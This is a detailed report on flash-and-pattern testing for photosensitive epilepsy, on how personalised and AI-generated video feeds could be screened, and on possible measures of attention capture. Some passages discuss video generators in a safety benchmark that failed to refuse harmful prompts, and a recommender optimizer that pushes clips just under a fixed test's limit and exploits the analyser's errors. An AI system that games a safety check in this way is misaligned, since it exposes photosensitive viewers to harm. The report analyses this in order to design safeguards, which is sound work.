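The best-known flash test is the Harding Flash and Pattern Analyzer, a program from Cambridge Research Systems that has been on sale since 2001. According to its documentation, HardingFPA, the program corrects for motion and noise, detects luminance changes of at least 20 cd/m² at each pixel, and counts each pixel's opposing changes over the preceding second.

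The test draws its results as graphs alongside the video. One line shows how many times the most active quarter of the picture has changed in the past second. When that line reaches seven, the video has usually failed. Separate risk lines for brightness, red and stripes show how close the video is to failing.

A flash sequence that exceeds the limits on rate and brightness but not on area gets a warning, which the program calls "Pass with Caution". The sequence fails if the flashing area exceeds 25 per cent. An editor may have good reason to fix a warning, because converting a video to another format or frame rate can enlarge the flashing area enough for the video to fail.

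The program also issues an "extended failure" if at least 80 per cent of the frames in the past five seconds have warnings close to the failure threshold. Continuous flashing can trigger this after four seconds. The clip that flashes on a quarter of the screen would probably fail this way if it ran long enough. The clip that alternates between 30 and 49 cd/m² would never do so, because each change is smaller than 20 cd/m².

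A stationary pattern fails only if it has at least six pairs of stripes, covers more than 40 per cent of the screen and lasts more than half a second. Waves, net curtains and stacks of paper can cause pattern warnings but rarely cause failures. Text or people in front of a striped background may break it into pieces small enough to pass. In one example, stripes with a luminance difference of 50 cd/m² covered 46 per cent of the screen but passed because the camera was panning and zooming.

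### How the main rules differ

Jordan and Vanderheiden compared five sets of rules: those of the ITU, ISO, WCAG and Ofcom (which took over from the ITC as Britain's regulator), and joint guidelines from Japan's public and commercial broadcasters.

| Rules | Flashes allowed per second | Smallest change that counts | Area limit | Defines saturated red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 3, with an exception for spacing | 20 cd/m², or a contrast of 1/17 in bright HDR | 25% of the screen | No |
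| Ofcom | 3, with an exception for spacing | 20 cd/m² | 25% of the screen | No |
| Japan | 1.5, 3 or 5, depending on the change | 10% of the signal range in SDR | 25% of the screen | No |
| ISO | 3 | 20 cd/m² | 25% of the screen | Yes |
| WCAG | 3 | A tenth of white's luminance | 25% of any 10-degree field of view | Yes, in a note |

WCAG's brightness limit is the same as the others' on a screen whose white is 200 cd/m². The Japanese limit can give different results because it applies to the signal before it is converted to luminance. A change from black to 22 per cent of the signal range adds only 5.5 cd/m², so it does not count under ITU's rule, but it is a substantial flash under the Japanese rules. Near white, a change of 9 per cent of the signal range can add 38 cd/m², which counts under ITU's rule but not under the Japanese rules.

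The Japanese rules also vary the permitted rate. They allow five flashes a second for up to two seconds if the brightness changes by 10 to 20 per cent. For larger changes, the limit is three flashes a second, or one and a half (three single changes) if at least 80 per cent of the screen changes at once. A quick series of cuts between bright and dark scenes could therefore pass in Britain and fail in Japan.

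WCAG differs most from the other rules on area. Its limit is a quarter of any circle 10 degrees wide in the viewer's sight, roughly the size of the central region where flashes are most provocative. The flickering disc that Alais and colleagues used to draw attention was 2.8 degrees wide. Four such discs close together would exceed WCAG's limit but cover about 2.4 per cent of their screen, far below the 25 per cent limit in the other rules. Jordan and Vanderheiden estimate that, on a 19-inch monitor, the most provocative flashing within WCAG's area limit would put about 16 per cent of sensitive people at risk, compared with 57 per cent under the 25 per cent limit. A stricter, optional level of WCAG prohibits anything that flashes more than three times a second, whatever its brightness or area.

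The ISO (2016) standard is designed for image content regardless of the device that shows it. Unlike the others, it allows flashing above 65 flashes a second, because few people respond to flashing that fast. Jordan and Vanderheiden point out that this wording could allow a video on a very fast display to flash at the hazardous rate of 50 a second for part of a second, if faster flashing during the rest brought the total above 65.

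### Whether the rules prevented seizures

Jordan and Vanderheiden report "some success" in reducing complaints and cases in Britain and Japan, where authorities or broadcasters enforced the rules. Gasparini and colleagues say the new rules in Japan were associated with fewer seizures attributed to television.

Several other changes could have contributed to that decline. The *Pokémon* broadcast made 1997 an extraordinary year, so later years would almost certainly have had fewer cases even without rules. Flat screens gradually replaced flickering cathode-ray televisions. Parents who had heard about the incident may have made their children sit further back, and families may have become less likely to blame television as news coverage faded.

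The British record is also hard to interpret. Jordan and Vanderheiden searched Ofcom's published decisions from 2005 to 2021 and found 30 broadcasts that had exceeded the limits, or fewer than two a year. Viewers submitted 80 per cent of the complaints behind these decisions, so the count would probably miss a dangerous broadcast that nobody complained about. The figures count breaches, not seizures. The London Olympics film of 2007 broke the rules although analysers were available, so that failure is better evidence of how people used the test than of the test's limits.

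Clinical evidence gives a better reason to think the rules help. In tests of 170 photosensitive patients, nearly 90 per cent responded to 16 flashes a second, while far fewer responded to three, the rate the rules permit. So removing large, bright, fast flashes from television should prevent some seizures, but we can't estimate how many from these data.

### Risks that ITU acknowledges

The ITU expects its guidance to protect the overwhelming majority of photosensitive people, but accepts that it can't eliminate the risk for the most susceptible. Jordan and Vanderheiden mention rare patients who respond to a single bright flash. The ITU argues that limits strict enough to protect such people would spoil the picture for everyone else, and suggests filters in the television set instead.

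The effect of long exposure is another gap. ITU describes the cumulative risk from repeated sequences of harmful flashes as unknown. It also warns that flashing for more than five seconds might be dangerous even if it complies with every limit. Ofcom and ISO give similar warnings, but none of the three sets stricter limits on brightness, area or rate for long sequences. One company has tried to fill this gap with the Harding analyser's "extended failure".

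A programme is riskier in a dark room, on a larger or brighter screen, or from close up, so the ITU advises watching in a well-lit room from at least two metres away. The test assumes that white on the screen is 200 cd/m². If someone turns the screen up so that white reaches 500 cd/m², a change the test measured as 20 cd/m² becomes 50 cd/m². Jordan and Vanderheiden think the assumption is still reasonable for most indoor viewing, because people usually choose settings near or below 200 cd/m², even on phones that can go much brighter. In cinemas, white is only 48 cd/m², but eyes adapted to the dark may react to smaller changes, and nobody knows how much protection the limits would give if designers scaled them down to match.

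*Photic- and pattern-induced seizures* (2005), an expert consensus for the Epilepsy Foundation, notes that these principles are harder to apply to interactive media than to a recorded programme, which an analyst can check frame by frame before broadcast.

Even for recorded programmes, two analysers that follow ITU's guidance can disagree, because they may filter noise, correct for motion or define red differently. ITU wrote in the 2005 version of its guidance that a unified measurement specification needed further study, and it repeated the sentence in the 2023 version.

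## Screening personalised and generated video for flashes

A broadcaster tests a master copy of a finished programme. Two analysers may disagree about that copy, but every viewer gets the same pictures in the same order. A personalised feed has no master copy, because software picks each clip for one viewer, often moments before it plays, and in some systems generates it too. The order of the clips also differs between viewers. Even for ordinary television, ITU notes that no single organization controls the whole chain from camera to screen.

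### Joins, swipes and sizes

Suppose one clip ends with two full-screen flashes in its last half second, and the next opens with two in its first half second. Each clip passes on its own, because the rules allow up to three flashes in a second. Played back to back, they show four flashes in one second and break the limit. The cut between them can add another change in brightness if one clip ends on a bright picture and the next begins on a dark one.

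Playing clips back to back can also make permitted flashing last more than five seconds, which the ITU considers a possible risk. Three seconds of flashing at the end of one clip and three at the start of the next would make six.

A service with a million clips has about a trillion possible ordered pairs, so it can't test every join in advance. Storing the time, size and position of every large change in brightness with each clip would take less computation. When the viewer moved on, the app would combine the records for the last second watched of the old clip and the first second of the new one. If the total exceeded the flash limit, the app could hold a steady picture for a second, which would keep flashes from both clips out of the same one-second period. The records would have to cover the whole clip, because people swipe away at any point.

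Researchers have already found this dependence on the viewer in interactive graphics. Northeastern University's *Photosensitive Accessibility for Interactive Data Visualizations* describes tests of 1,132 interactive and animated visualizations. The risk scores varied significantly with who was using the graphic, and the researchers concluded that current methods are unreliable for interactive ones.

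Display size also affects whether an animation passes. Jordan ran PEAT, the free analyser for web content, on a GIF (a short looping animation) of a spinning beacon light. The GIF passed at its original size, but a triple-sized version exceeded both the brightness and the red limits. Tripling the width and height multiplies the area by nine, so a flash that covered 3 per cent of the tested region would grow to 27 per cent. Jordan adds that several looping GIFs close together might also be a hazard. An analyser needs to play a GIF at least twice to include the transition from its last frame back to its first.

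### Four places to test

A service could test video for flashes during generation, at upload, after the feed is assembled or on the viewer's device. Later tests can use more information about what the viewer will see, but they leave less time to act on the results.

| Place | What the test can take into account | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Every frame, while the clip is still easy to remake | Later editing and compression, joins, the screen |
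| Upload | The finished file, including clips made by people | Joins, displayed size, the screen |
| Assembled feed | Joins, displayed size, neighbouring clips, banners | Screen brightness, viewing distance |
| Device | Everything on the screen, and the screen's size and brightness | Flashes before the filter reacts, and video it can't read |

Video games offer a precedent for testing in the generator, since no two sessions of a game produce the same pictures. Electronic Arts (EA) has released IRIS, a tool that finds frames in recorded video that could affect photosensitive players, as open-source software, according to EA's *Electronic Arts Continues to Move Inclusive Gaming Forward* (2023). In 2024 EA described a plugin that runs the analysis inside the game engine while developers play. Developers can then fix an explosion in the game itself instead of editing a recording, though their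 test sessions will cover only some of what players later encounter. A feed's generator could run the same kind of test. Kuaishou's system already spends about three minutes on each video, so a flash test would probably add little delay.

Safety tests for video generators have started to include flashing, but they are poorly equipped to detect it. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven video generators with 780 prompts across 13 categories of risk. One category, physical harm, includes rapid flashing that may trigger photosensitive epilepsy. The four open-source generators never refused a prompt in any category, and Nova Reel, which refused most often, still failed to refuse 37 per cent. Potter and colleagues rate all seven as unsafe on physical harm.

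However, they had the AI model GPT-4o judge whether each video was harmful from ten of its frames. If those frames were evenly spaced over an eight-second video, they would be about 0.8 seconds apart. At ten flashes a second, eight full flashes could occur between one frame and the next. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on 86 per cent of its judgements, but that figure covers all kinds of harm. The results therefore show that generators accept harmful requests, but provide little evidence of how often the videos flash. Running an ordinary flash test on every frame would be a better way to judge videos in this category.

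An upload test covers clips from any source, and it protects viewers who don't know they are photosensitive. South, Saffo and Borkin (2021) argue in *Detecting and defending against seizure-inducing GIFs in social media* that weaknesses in existing detection systems have let attackers target photosensitive people on popular platforms. They interviewed photosensitive people, built a browser extension that detects and disarms risky GIFs and videos, and tested it on simulated GIFs and on real ones from social media. They also measured how common seizure-inducing GIFs are on several platforms, a figure that a platform needs to predict how many of its alarms will be false.

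Testing the assembled feed means testing what the app draws on the screen. PEAT can already do this on a small scale. A University of Maryland guide lists a function that records the window of a browser or other application for PEAT to analyse. A platform could run simulated users through its feed and test the recordings in the same way, which would reveal how often joins cause failures. Testing every real session this way would require a much faster tool. Trace R&D Center's *Open-Source Photosensitive Epilepsy Analysis Tool* also describes PEAT as "breaking in slow motion" and says that Jordan is developing a replacement.

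### Software that detects and removes flashes

Analysing every pixel is slow, so some newer tools simplify the analysis. *FlashGuard* (Pendyala, 2025) measures how quickly colours change at a grid of points on the screen. A 50-by-50 grid has 2,500 points, compared with 786,432 pixels on a 1,024-by-768 screen. This cuts the work by 99.7 per cent and makes live detection practical.

Pendyala generated 1,000 ten-second videos with flashing backgrounds and shapes, and used PEAT to label each one risky or safe. A simple statistical model learned from 800 of them how much colour change made a PEAT failure likely. In testing, it caught 86 of 100 risky videos and wrongly flagged 26 of 100 safe ones. These figures measure agreement with PEAT and don't account for PEAT's errors. Results would also differ on real feeds, because most real clips contain no flashing backgrounds.

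FlashGuard then darkens the flashing area and blends its colours with the average of the last 15 frames. In 200 high-risk videos, this cut the number of frames in which PEAT detected flashing by 92 per cent. That figure is for frames rather than whole videos, and a video could still fail if its remaining flashes came close together.

Barbu, Banda and Katz (2019), in *Deep video-to-video transformations for accessibility with an application to photosensitivity*, trained neural networks to repair the picture instead of darkening it. They took 200,000 short clips from popular YouTube videos, added flashes and risky patterns by computer, and trained the networks to recover the originals. This is easier than collecting dangerous videos and repairing them by hand, because the original clip is the correct answer.

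People then compared treated and untreated clips side by side. When the added flashing was strong, they judged the treated clip to flash less in 74 to 82 per cent of comparisons, depending on the network. On clips with no added flashes, their choices were close to chance, so the networks mostly left harmless video alone. One network did damage the picture, and people preferred the quality of its version of an ordinary clip only 27 per cent of the time. MIT, which offers the method for licence in *Making Screens Safe for those with Photosensitivity*, nevertheless promises safety "without degradation of video quality".

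Barbu and colleagues also treated real videos that had caused seizures. Existing detection tools rated the originals as extremely likely to cause harm and the treated versions as very unlikely to. But there was no clinical test with photosensitive patients, so the treated videos may flash less without being safe. The clips were also only 64 by 64 pixels. Another experiment confirmed that the networks need to compare frames over time. When one network received a single frame instead of a sequence, people preferred the full version's output 94 per cent of the time.

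A cruder method is to delete the frames that cause the flashes. *Flikcer* (2021) describes a website and browser extension that do this at low, medium or high strength. The viewer chooses the strength, and a higher setting makes the video safer but removes more of the original.

### Filters on the viewer's device

A filter in the television or phone works on whatever reaches the screen, including flashes that come from joins or faulty encoding. For very sensitive viewers, ITU suggests an optional filter that weakens rapid changes between frames. It would typically reduce changes at 10 or more per second by at least 20 decibels, which is a factor of ten:

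$$\frac{\text{change after}}{\text{change before}} = 10^{-20/20} = 0.1$$

A flicker between 50 and 150 cd/m² would then become one between about 95 and 105, a change of 10, which is half the minimum that counts as a flash. A full swing from black to white, 200 cd/m² in ordinary video, would still become a change of 20, which is exactly that minimum. Slower flashes, to which some patients respond, might be reduced much less.

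Filtering out flicker also blurs motion, because a moving object changes the brightness of each point it crosses. The simplest filter would show the average of the last tenth of a second, or six frames at 60 frames a second. It would remove a regular flicker at 10 per second, but a ball that crossed the screen in one second would smear across a tenth of the screen's width. A smooth flicker at 15 per second would still keep more than a fifth of its strength, so a filter that met ITU's figure across the range would have to be stronger. ITU therefore describes an adaptive filter, leaves the details to manufacturers, and accepts a trade-off between protection and blur. For extremely photosensitive people, it also describes a purely optical filter that reflects deep red light and dims all other light evenly.

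Apple has put a filter of a different kind into ordinary products. In 2023 it added an option called Dim Flashing Lights to its phones and television boxes, as AppleInsider's *tvOS 16.4 & iOS 16.4 have a new safety feature* reported. The option works only on what Apple calls "supported" video. Apple's *Video Flashing Reduction* (2023) sets out the algorithm. For each frame, i, it compares the average luminance of the picture, l, with the level to which the viewer's eyes have probably adapted, a:

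$$c_i = \frac{l_i}{a_i} - 1$$

Filters then pick out the rates of change that people find uncomfortable. Apple chose these filters to suit the display's size and peak brightness. A broadcast test has to use assumed values for both. The algorithm adds up the result over a fraction of a second and converts it to a risk score from 0 to 100. A separate step sets the score to zero for isolated scene cuts, which are very visible but less likely to cause discomfort.

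The higher the score, the more the device reduces contrast and brightness:

$$l_{out} = f_L\left[\,a(1-f_C) + f_C\,l_{in}\right]$$

At a risk score of 10, Apple's default settings give a contrast factor, f_C, of 0.5 and a brightness factor, f_L, of 0.75. If the eyes have adapted to 300 cd/m² and the original video alternates between 100 and 500 cd/m², the adjusted video alternates between 150 and 300 cd/m². At a score of 100, the contrast factor falls to zero and the whole picture becomes uniform grey.

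Apple warns that the first few flashes may get through, because the device can't dim a flash before detecting it. At 12 flashes a second, four flashes take a third of a second. The same algorithm can also analyse a file in advance and annotate it, which would remove the delay for stored clips. Because the algorithm reduces each frame to its average luminance, it understates flashes that fill only part of the screen and can't apply the special rule for saturated red. Apple based the filters on how visible flicker is and compared them with ratings of discomfort, not with seizures. The document gives no rate of missed or false detections.

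Apps can also check whether a viewer has turned on the setting to dim flashes and, if so, play a version without them, as Apple's developer page *Flashing lights* shows. A feed could use this check to leave out risky clips altogether. That would protect the viewer from the first flash onwards, but only if the platform had already tested its clips.

Browser extensions give viewers more control. Chrome Web Store's *NeuroShield* describes one that divides each frame into 16 zones, partly to catch a flashing advertisement in one corner that an average over the whole frame would miss. Viewers can set its threshold from one to five flashes a second. Browser security stops it from reading the pixels of some videos, so it offers a general protective filter for those. Such tools may have few users. The page for South's extension, Chrome Web Store's *PhotosensitivityPal*, lists 33 users and a last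 update in February 2022.

All of these filters work only if the viewer switches them on, and many photosensitive people don't know that they need one. Device filters therefore can't replace a test at upload or on the assembled feed.

### Warnings and reports from viewers

Platforms that don't test video rely on warnings, settings and complaints. Somebody has to notice the flashing before a warning can be added. Swanborough reports in *Elon Musk's new X post puts people with epilepsy at risk* that when Elon Musk, the owner of X, posted a nine-second flashing GIF without a warning, a user said it had caused her partner to have a seizure. The Epilepsy Society, a British charity, advised photosensitive users to turn off autoplay.

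That advice helps only if autoplay stays off. Williams, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Not Only Annoying but Dangerous*, surveyed 38 photosensitive social media users. Twenty-two knew about autoplay settings, but seven said their settings had reset, for example after an update. Thirty-six came across dangerous content at least sometimes, and eight had received dangerous GIFs sent on purpose. Half had tried to report such content and found no suitable category on any platform. The survey can't show how common these experiences are among all photosensitive people, since those with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer. Even so, the missing report category is a clear fault that platforms could easily fix.

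Complaints about flashing images can work when they reach someone who can act. The Epilepsy Society found that trolls were using GIFs from the library GIPHY to attack people with epilepsy, and that many epilepsy-related searches there returned flashing images. GIPHY acted promptly after the charity raised this. A complaint about a personalised clip would achieve less, because the next viewer may get a different clip with the same fault.

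South, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploratory thematic analysis of crowdsourced photosensitivity warnings*, studied warnings that viewers had written about flashing scenes in films. Viewers can warn one another this way because they all watch the same film. If software made a clip for a narrow group, few people would have watched it early enough to warn the others.

### Why most alarms would be false

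Automatic testing at the scale of a platform runs into a problem of arithmetic. Suppose that 1 clip in 10,000 is hazardous, and that a test catches 99 per cent of hazardous clips and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones. A million clips would include 100 hazardous ones, of which the test would catch 99. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 safe clips. If p is the share of clips that are hazardous, s the share of those that the test catches and f the share of safe clips that it flags, the chance that a flagged clip is hazardous is:

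$$P(\text{hazardous} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f(1-p)} = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%$$

The table compares this test with two alternatives. One has the error rates that Pendyala measured for FlashGuard. The other runs the 99 per cent test, then checks every flagged clip with a second test that has the same error rates but whose errors are independent of the first's.

| Test, on a million clips | Hazardous clips caught | Hazardous clips missed | Safe clips flagged | Hazardous share of flagged clips |
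|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% caught, 1% false alarms | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1 in 102 |
| 86% caught, 26% false alarms | 86 | 14 | 259,974 | 1 in 3,024 |
| 99% test, then an independent check | 98 | 2 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |

The independent check removes nearly all the false alarms but leads to about one more missed clip. Two analysers that both follow the ITU's rules would do worse, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Human reviewers couldn't easily do this check either. If every flagged clip in the first row lasted a minute and took 30 minutes to check by hand, the work would take over 5,000 hours.

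The harm from false alarms depends on what the platform does with flagged clips. Blocking 9,999 harmless clips would anger the people who made them. Dimming a second or two of each would do little harm, and many viewers wouldn't notice. A platform could therefore use a sensitive test to trigger dimming and a stricter one to block a clip, and save human review for clips about to reach a large audience. If one viewer in 4,000 is susceptible, a missed clip with 1,000 viewers would probably reach no one at risk, while one with ten million would reach about 2,500 people at risk. Fisher and colleagues say the one-in-4,000 figure may be too low because of selection bias.

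The share of hazardous clips might also change. If flashing attracted clicks, a system that made variants of its most successful clips would copy any hazardous ones that the test had missed. Many of the copies would probably pass the test for the same reason the originals did. A platform that measured the test's error rate once, on clips made by people, could not assume the same rate for clips from an optimizer.

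### Crowding just below the limit

An optimizer that has to pass a fixed test will treat everything below the limit as equally acceptable. Let h be the amount of flashing in a clip, R(h) its reward and T the limit. The search then solves:

$$\max_h\ R(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h \le T$$

If reward rises with flashing, which is still a conjecture for deployed systems, the best permitted choice is h = T. The search would reach that value without any intention to evade the test.

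FlashGuard, though designed to protect viewers, leaves treated video only just inside the limit. To set the strength of the dimming, Pendyala took 200 videos with added white flashes and looked for the least darkening that would make each one pass PEAT, so as to preserve as much of the picture as possible. Barbu and colleagues trained a generator directly on a flash detector's score, so that it added flashes to clips and produced results on both sides of the limit. They needed these clips to teach their repair networks which flashes to remove and which to leave.

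Small measurement errors matter much more when clips crowd just under the limit. An analyser might underestimate every flashing area by one percentage point. If the limit were 25 per cent of the screen, and 1,000 clips made by people had flashing areas spread evenly from 0 to 50 per cent, it would wrongly pass about 20 of them. If an optimizer had instead pushed 1,000 clips as close to the measured limit as it could, nearly all of them would actually exceed the limit.

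A safety margin allows for such errors. If screens might be up to 1.5 times as bright as the test assumes, the platform can divide the limit on brightness changes by 1.5, from 20 cd/m² to about 13. The optimizer may then make many clips with changes just below 13, but even on the brightest of those screens the changes would stay under 20. The stricter limit also rejects some harmless lightning and concert footage. A platform could avoid some of these rejections by applying the stricter limit only to generated clips, which the software can easily remake.

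Even with a margin, the optimizer can use all the flashing that the test permits. A penalty that grows with the amount of flashing would remove the incentive. Suppose each percentage point of flashing area usually adds 0.01 to a clip's reward. Under a pass-or-fail test, the search will increase flashing up to the limit. If the system also subtracts 0.02 for each point, a clip will contain flashes only when they add more than 0.02 per point. Subtracting the harm from the reward is more practical here than for most harms because software can measure flashing directly.

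However, the penalty relies on the same analyser, so the search may learn to exploit the analyser's mistakes. The platform should therefore check samples of the finished clips with a different analyser that is not used in training. It can also plot how close clips come to the limit. If the share just below the limit grows from month to month while clips from human creators show no such change, the optimizer is probably pushing clips towards the limit.

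## What a test for attention capture would have to measure

A platform can reject or penalise flashing because software can measure it frame by frame. Nobody has a comparable test for attention capture, and the origins of the flash test help explain why.

Flash testing became possible because the harm was clear and physical, it had a few measurable causes, and clinical data was available for setting limits. Doctors can recognise a seizure, and almost nobody wants to have one. Software can measure the rate, area, brightness and colour of flashes in a video. Experiments on photosensitive patients had shown roughly what share of them would respond at a given level. The link between the limits and the clinical data is still a little loose, because Jordan and Vanderheiden explain that the brightness and area limits came from tests with striped patterns, which researchers expected to affect the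 brain much as flashes do.

### Why capture is harder to limit

Most attention capture does no harm. *35+ years of the additional singleton task* (Theeuwes, 2026) reviews experiments in which an oddly coloured shape typically delays people by about 27 to 40 milliseconds. The delay rises to 370 to 580 milliseconds when the odd shape appears only once in the experiment and takes people by surprise. Half a second could matter to a driver who comes across furniture in the road (Theeuwes's example), but not to someone scrolling through a feed. People fear losing hours to feeds, and no single capture causes that.

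Capture is also often welcome. Drivers benefit when the lights of a police car draw their attention, whether or not they meant to look.

Capture depends partly on things outside the video file. In one of Theeuwes's experiments, an odd colour had no effect when there were five shapes on the screen, a small effect with nine and a large one with 12 or 20. The rarity of the stimulus and the viewer's goal matter too, as the experiments on sudden onsets and odd colours showed. An app can record what else is on the screen and what the viewer has just watched, but its developers can only guess the viewer's goal.

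No clinical data exist for setting a limit on attention capture. The review *Exercise-based interventions for problematic short-video use* concludes that the available evidence doesn't establish that features such as personalised recommendations and effortless swiping impair people's control. A limit of 30 milliseconds of capture, for example, would be arbitrary because nobody knows how much harm it would prevent.

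Researchers do measure several things that could stand in for the missing harm, although they developed most of these measures for other purposes.

### Predicted salience

The salience program of 1998 predicts what will stand out in a still picture, but it does poorly on television advertisements. Ye and Wedel (2026), in *ViASNet*, found that the program's predictions had a correlation of only 0.07 with where people looked, compared with 0.57 for their own neural network. They trained the network on the eye movements of people watching 151 Dutch television advertisements, with about 20 viewers for each. It uses the pictures, the soundtrack and a written description of each scene.

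For each frame, the network predicts the probability, p, that a viewer is looking at each point, i. Ye and Wedel then calculate the entropy of this map, which is low when everyone looks at the same place and high when people look all over the frame:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

They treat frames with an entropy below 9.2 as engaging and those above 10.3 as unengaging. If these figures use natural logarithms, they are equivalent to gaze spread evenly over about 12 per cent and about 35 per cent of the picture, respectively. The link to engagement comes from earlier research, which found that viewers were more likely to skip advertisements that scattered their gaze.

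On 15 advertisements that the network had not seen, its predicted entropy correlated at 0.51 with the entropy of people's actual gaze. That is too weak for a pass-or-fail test. If a platform flagged the 10% of frames with the most concentrated predicted gaze, only about a third of them would be among the 10% with the most concentrated actual gaze, assuming both sets of scores followed bell curves.

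Many correctly flagged frames would also be false alarms, because concentrated gaze is often harmless. The frames with the lowest entropy tended to show a person, a face or the product in the middle of the picture, and a shot of a newsreader would score much the same. The network could also miss the more suspicious videos. Ye and Wedel observed that gaze tends to scatter after a cut, so a video that cut constantly to hold attention might score as unengaging.

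Ye and Wedel want advertisers to use the network to find weak scenes and improve or remove them. An optimizer could use the same score as a reward.

### Distance from natural images

Software can also measure how far a picture departs from the mixture of coarse and fine detail found in nature. In natural scenes, the amplitude of contrast, A, falls roughly in proportion to the fineness of the detail, f:

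$$A(f) \propto \frac{1}{f}$$

*A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* reports that departures from this pattern, computed from pixels alone, predict nearly half the variance in how uncomfortable people find photographs, paintings and random noise. In *Visual Discomfort and Variations in Chromaticity in Art and Nature*, a similar measure of colour differences correlated with average discomfort at 0.62 for one set of images and 0.43 for another. Individuals varied widely, and in the second set at least one person's discomfort decreased as the colour differences grew.

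Both measures concern discomfort, not attention capture. *A Cerebral Basis* cites studies in which an image property associated with unpleasantness was also associated with shorter looking times in adults and infants. An optimizer scored on watch time might therefore avoid some of these images even if no limit were imposed. A thumbnail with an enormous startled face could capture attention and still have natural image statistics.

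A test with a strict limit could raise false alarms about ordinary print, such as a page of a novel. *The Influence of Typography on Algorithms that Predict the Speed and Comfort* explains that successive lines of text resemble stripes, with enough contrast and the right spacing to cause discomfort and even seizures. *Trypophobia, skin disease, and the visual discomfort of natural textures* examined the clusters of holes that some people find repulsive and found that many of the image statistics researchers had blamed for the discomfort were just as common in generic textures.

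### Time lost on another task

The most direct measure of capture, used in the laboratory experiments, is how much a stimulus slows people down on another task. The basic effect has replicated many times.

The size of the delay depends heavily on the procedure, though. In Theeuwes's first version of the task, the target and the distractor swapped colours at random and the delay was about 130 milliseconds. When they kept the same colours throughout, it was 20 to 30 milliseconds. Later research found that most of the difference came from the previous trial, because people who had just found a red target were more easily distracted by red. The delay can also shrink with practice. In *Reduced contextual uncertainty facilitates learning what to attend to*, it fell from an average of 25.7 milliseconds in the first session to 12.6 in the second. A standard test would have to specify all of these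 details, much as the flash test is based on a screen whose white is 200 candelas per square metre.

Small delays also take many trials to measure. The rule of thumb for comparing click rates has a version for response times:

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of single response times and d is the delay to detect. If σ were 150 milliseconds, detecting a delay of 25.7 milliseconds would take about 550 trials with the stimulus and 550 without it. Detecting a delay of 12.6 milliseconds would take about 2,300 of each. A laboratory could run that many trials for a few suspect stimuli, but not for every clip on a platform.

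Finding the people who are most easily distracted is harder still. *Trait self-control does not predict attentional control* compared each person's scores on odd and even trials. Scores for how quickly people disengaged from a distractor correlated at 0.85 to 0.91, but scores for how selectively they attended correlated at only 0.38 to 0.67. Such low correlations matter less for ranking stimuli, because a test can average over many people.

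This test would raise a false alarm for anything interesting, including a friend's face. It also gives little information about people who are scrolling with no other task.

### Difficulty of stopping

Lost time is closer to what people complain about. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* predicts that autoplay and endless scrolling have stronger effects on people who are tired, distressed or bored. If that is right, a feature that is harmless to someone at lunchtime could be a problem when they are tired at two in the morning.

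Platforms already record when people stop, but the records are ambiguous. *WatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 popular short videos and two ways of choosing what to suggest after each one. People watched for longer in total when the suggestions resembled the current video than when they were varied. They left the platform after a video at about the same rate in both cases. The main difference was that people who got varied suggestions went back to the home feed more often. A researcher would infer from total watch time that similar videos made it harder to stop, but would see little difference in the exit rate.

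A platform could instead ask some viewers how long they intend to watch and record how far they overshoot. Someone who planned to watch for 20 minutes and stayed for 50 would have an overshoot of 30 minutes, while someone who planned to watch a two-hour film and finished it would have none. But people also change their plans happily, so the platform would need to ask about that too. *SwitchTube* (2026) measures the sense of agency, short-term satisfaction and long-term goals separately. The 46 participants in its field experiment were fairly heavy users, spending a median of 87 minutes a day in YouTube's mobile app, compared with 34 minutes for everyone in the survey they came from. A limit based on such a group might not suit lighter users.

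### What people watch and what they endorse

The last candidate measure is the gap between what people watch and what they say they want. It comes closest to the definition of a perceptual exploit.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues ran the clearest experiment in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read certain news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained a separate model to predict each answer, then used the models to recommend an article to new participants. The full experiment had 6,488 participants, and the main comparison covers 2,504 for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. Everyone then read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it.

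| Outcome | Article matched to actual preference | Article matched to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment, out of 7 | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off, out of 7 | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt time was well spent, out of 7 | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again, out of 7 | 3.30 | 3.48 |

An optimizer scored on clicks would choose the articles in the middle column, although they left people feeling less well off. People were slightly more willing to return to the service that matched their ideals, so a company that looked only at loyalty would have only a weak reason to prefer it. All of these outcomes come from a single article, and nobody checked whether people really were better off.

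In real feeds, the gap is smaller and depends on the topic. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users to rate the first ten tweets from Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Overall, users slightly preferred the engagement-based selection, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18. Tweets in the engagement-based selection were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations.

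Other studies also suggest that engagement and endorsement differ but are not opposites. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 per cent of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, 29 per cent preferred the baseline feed and the rest had no preference. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video platform that asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The answers were extremely sparse, but they correlated strongly with behaviour such as likes and viewing time, so engagement carries information about satisfaction.

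It is harder to say how many people have a marked gap. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked young adults to divide ten coins among the kinds of posts they would like in an ideal feed. They also recorded which posts the participants interacted with during one minute of scrolling. The 20 people in the final sample gave more coins to high-quality sources but didn't interact with them more. However, the researchers had excluded people who showed no gap, because they wanted to learn how the others explained it.

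A platform could track the gap with a measure from *Compass* (2026), the share of watch time that goes to videos a person has asked to avoid. If someone spent 12 minutes of an hour's viewing on such videos, the share would be 20 per cent.

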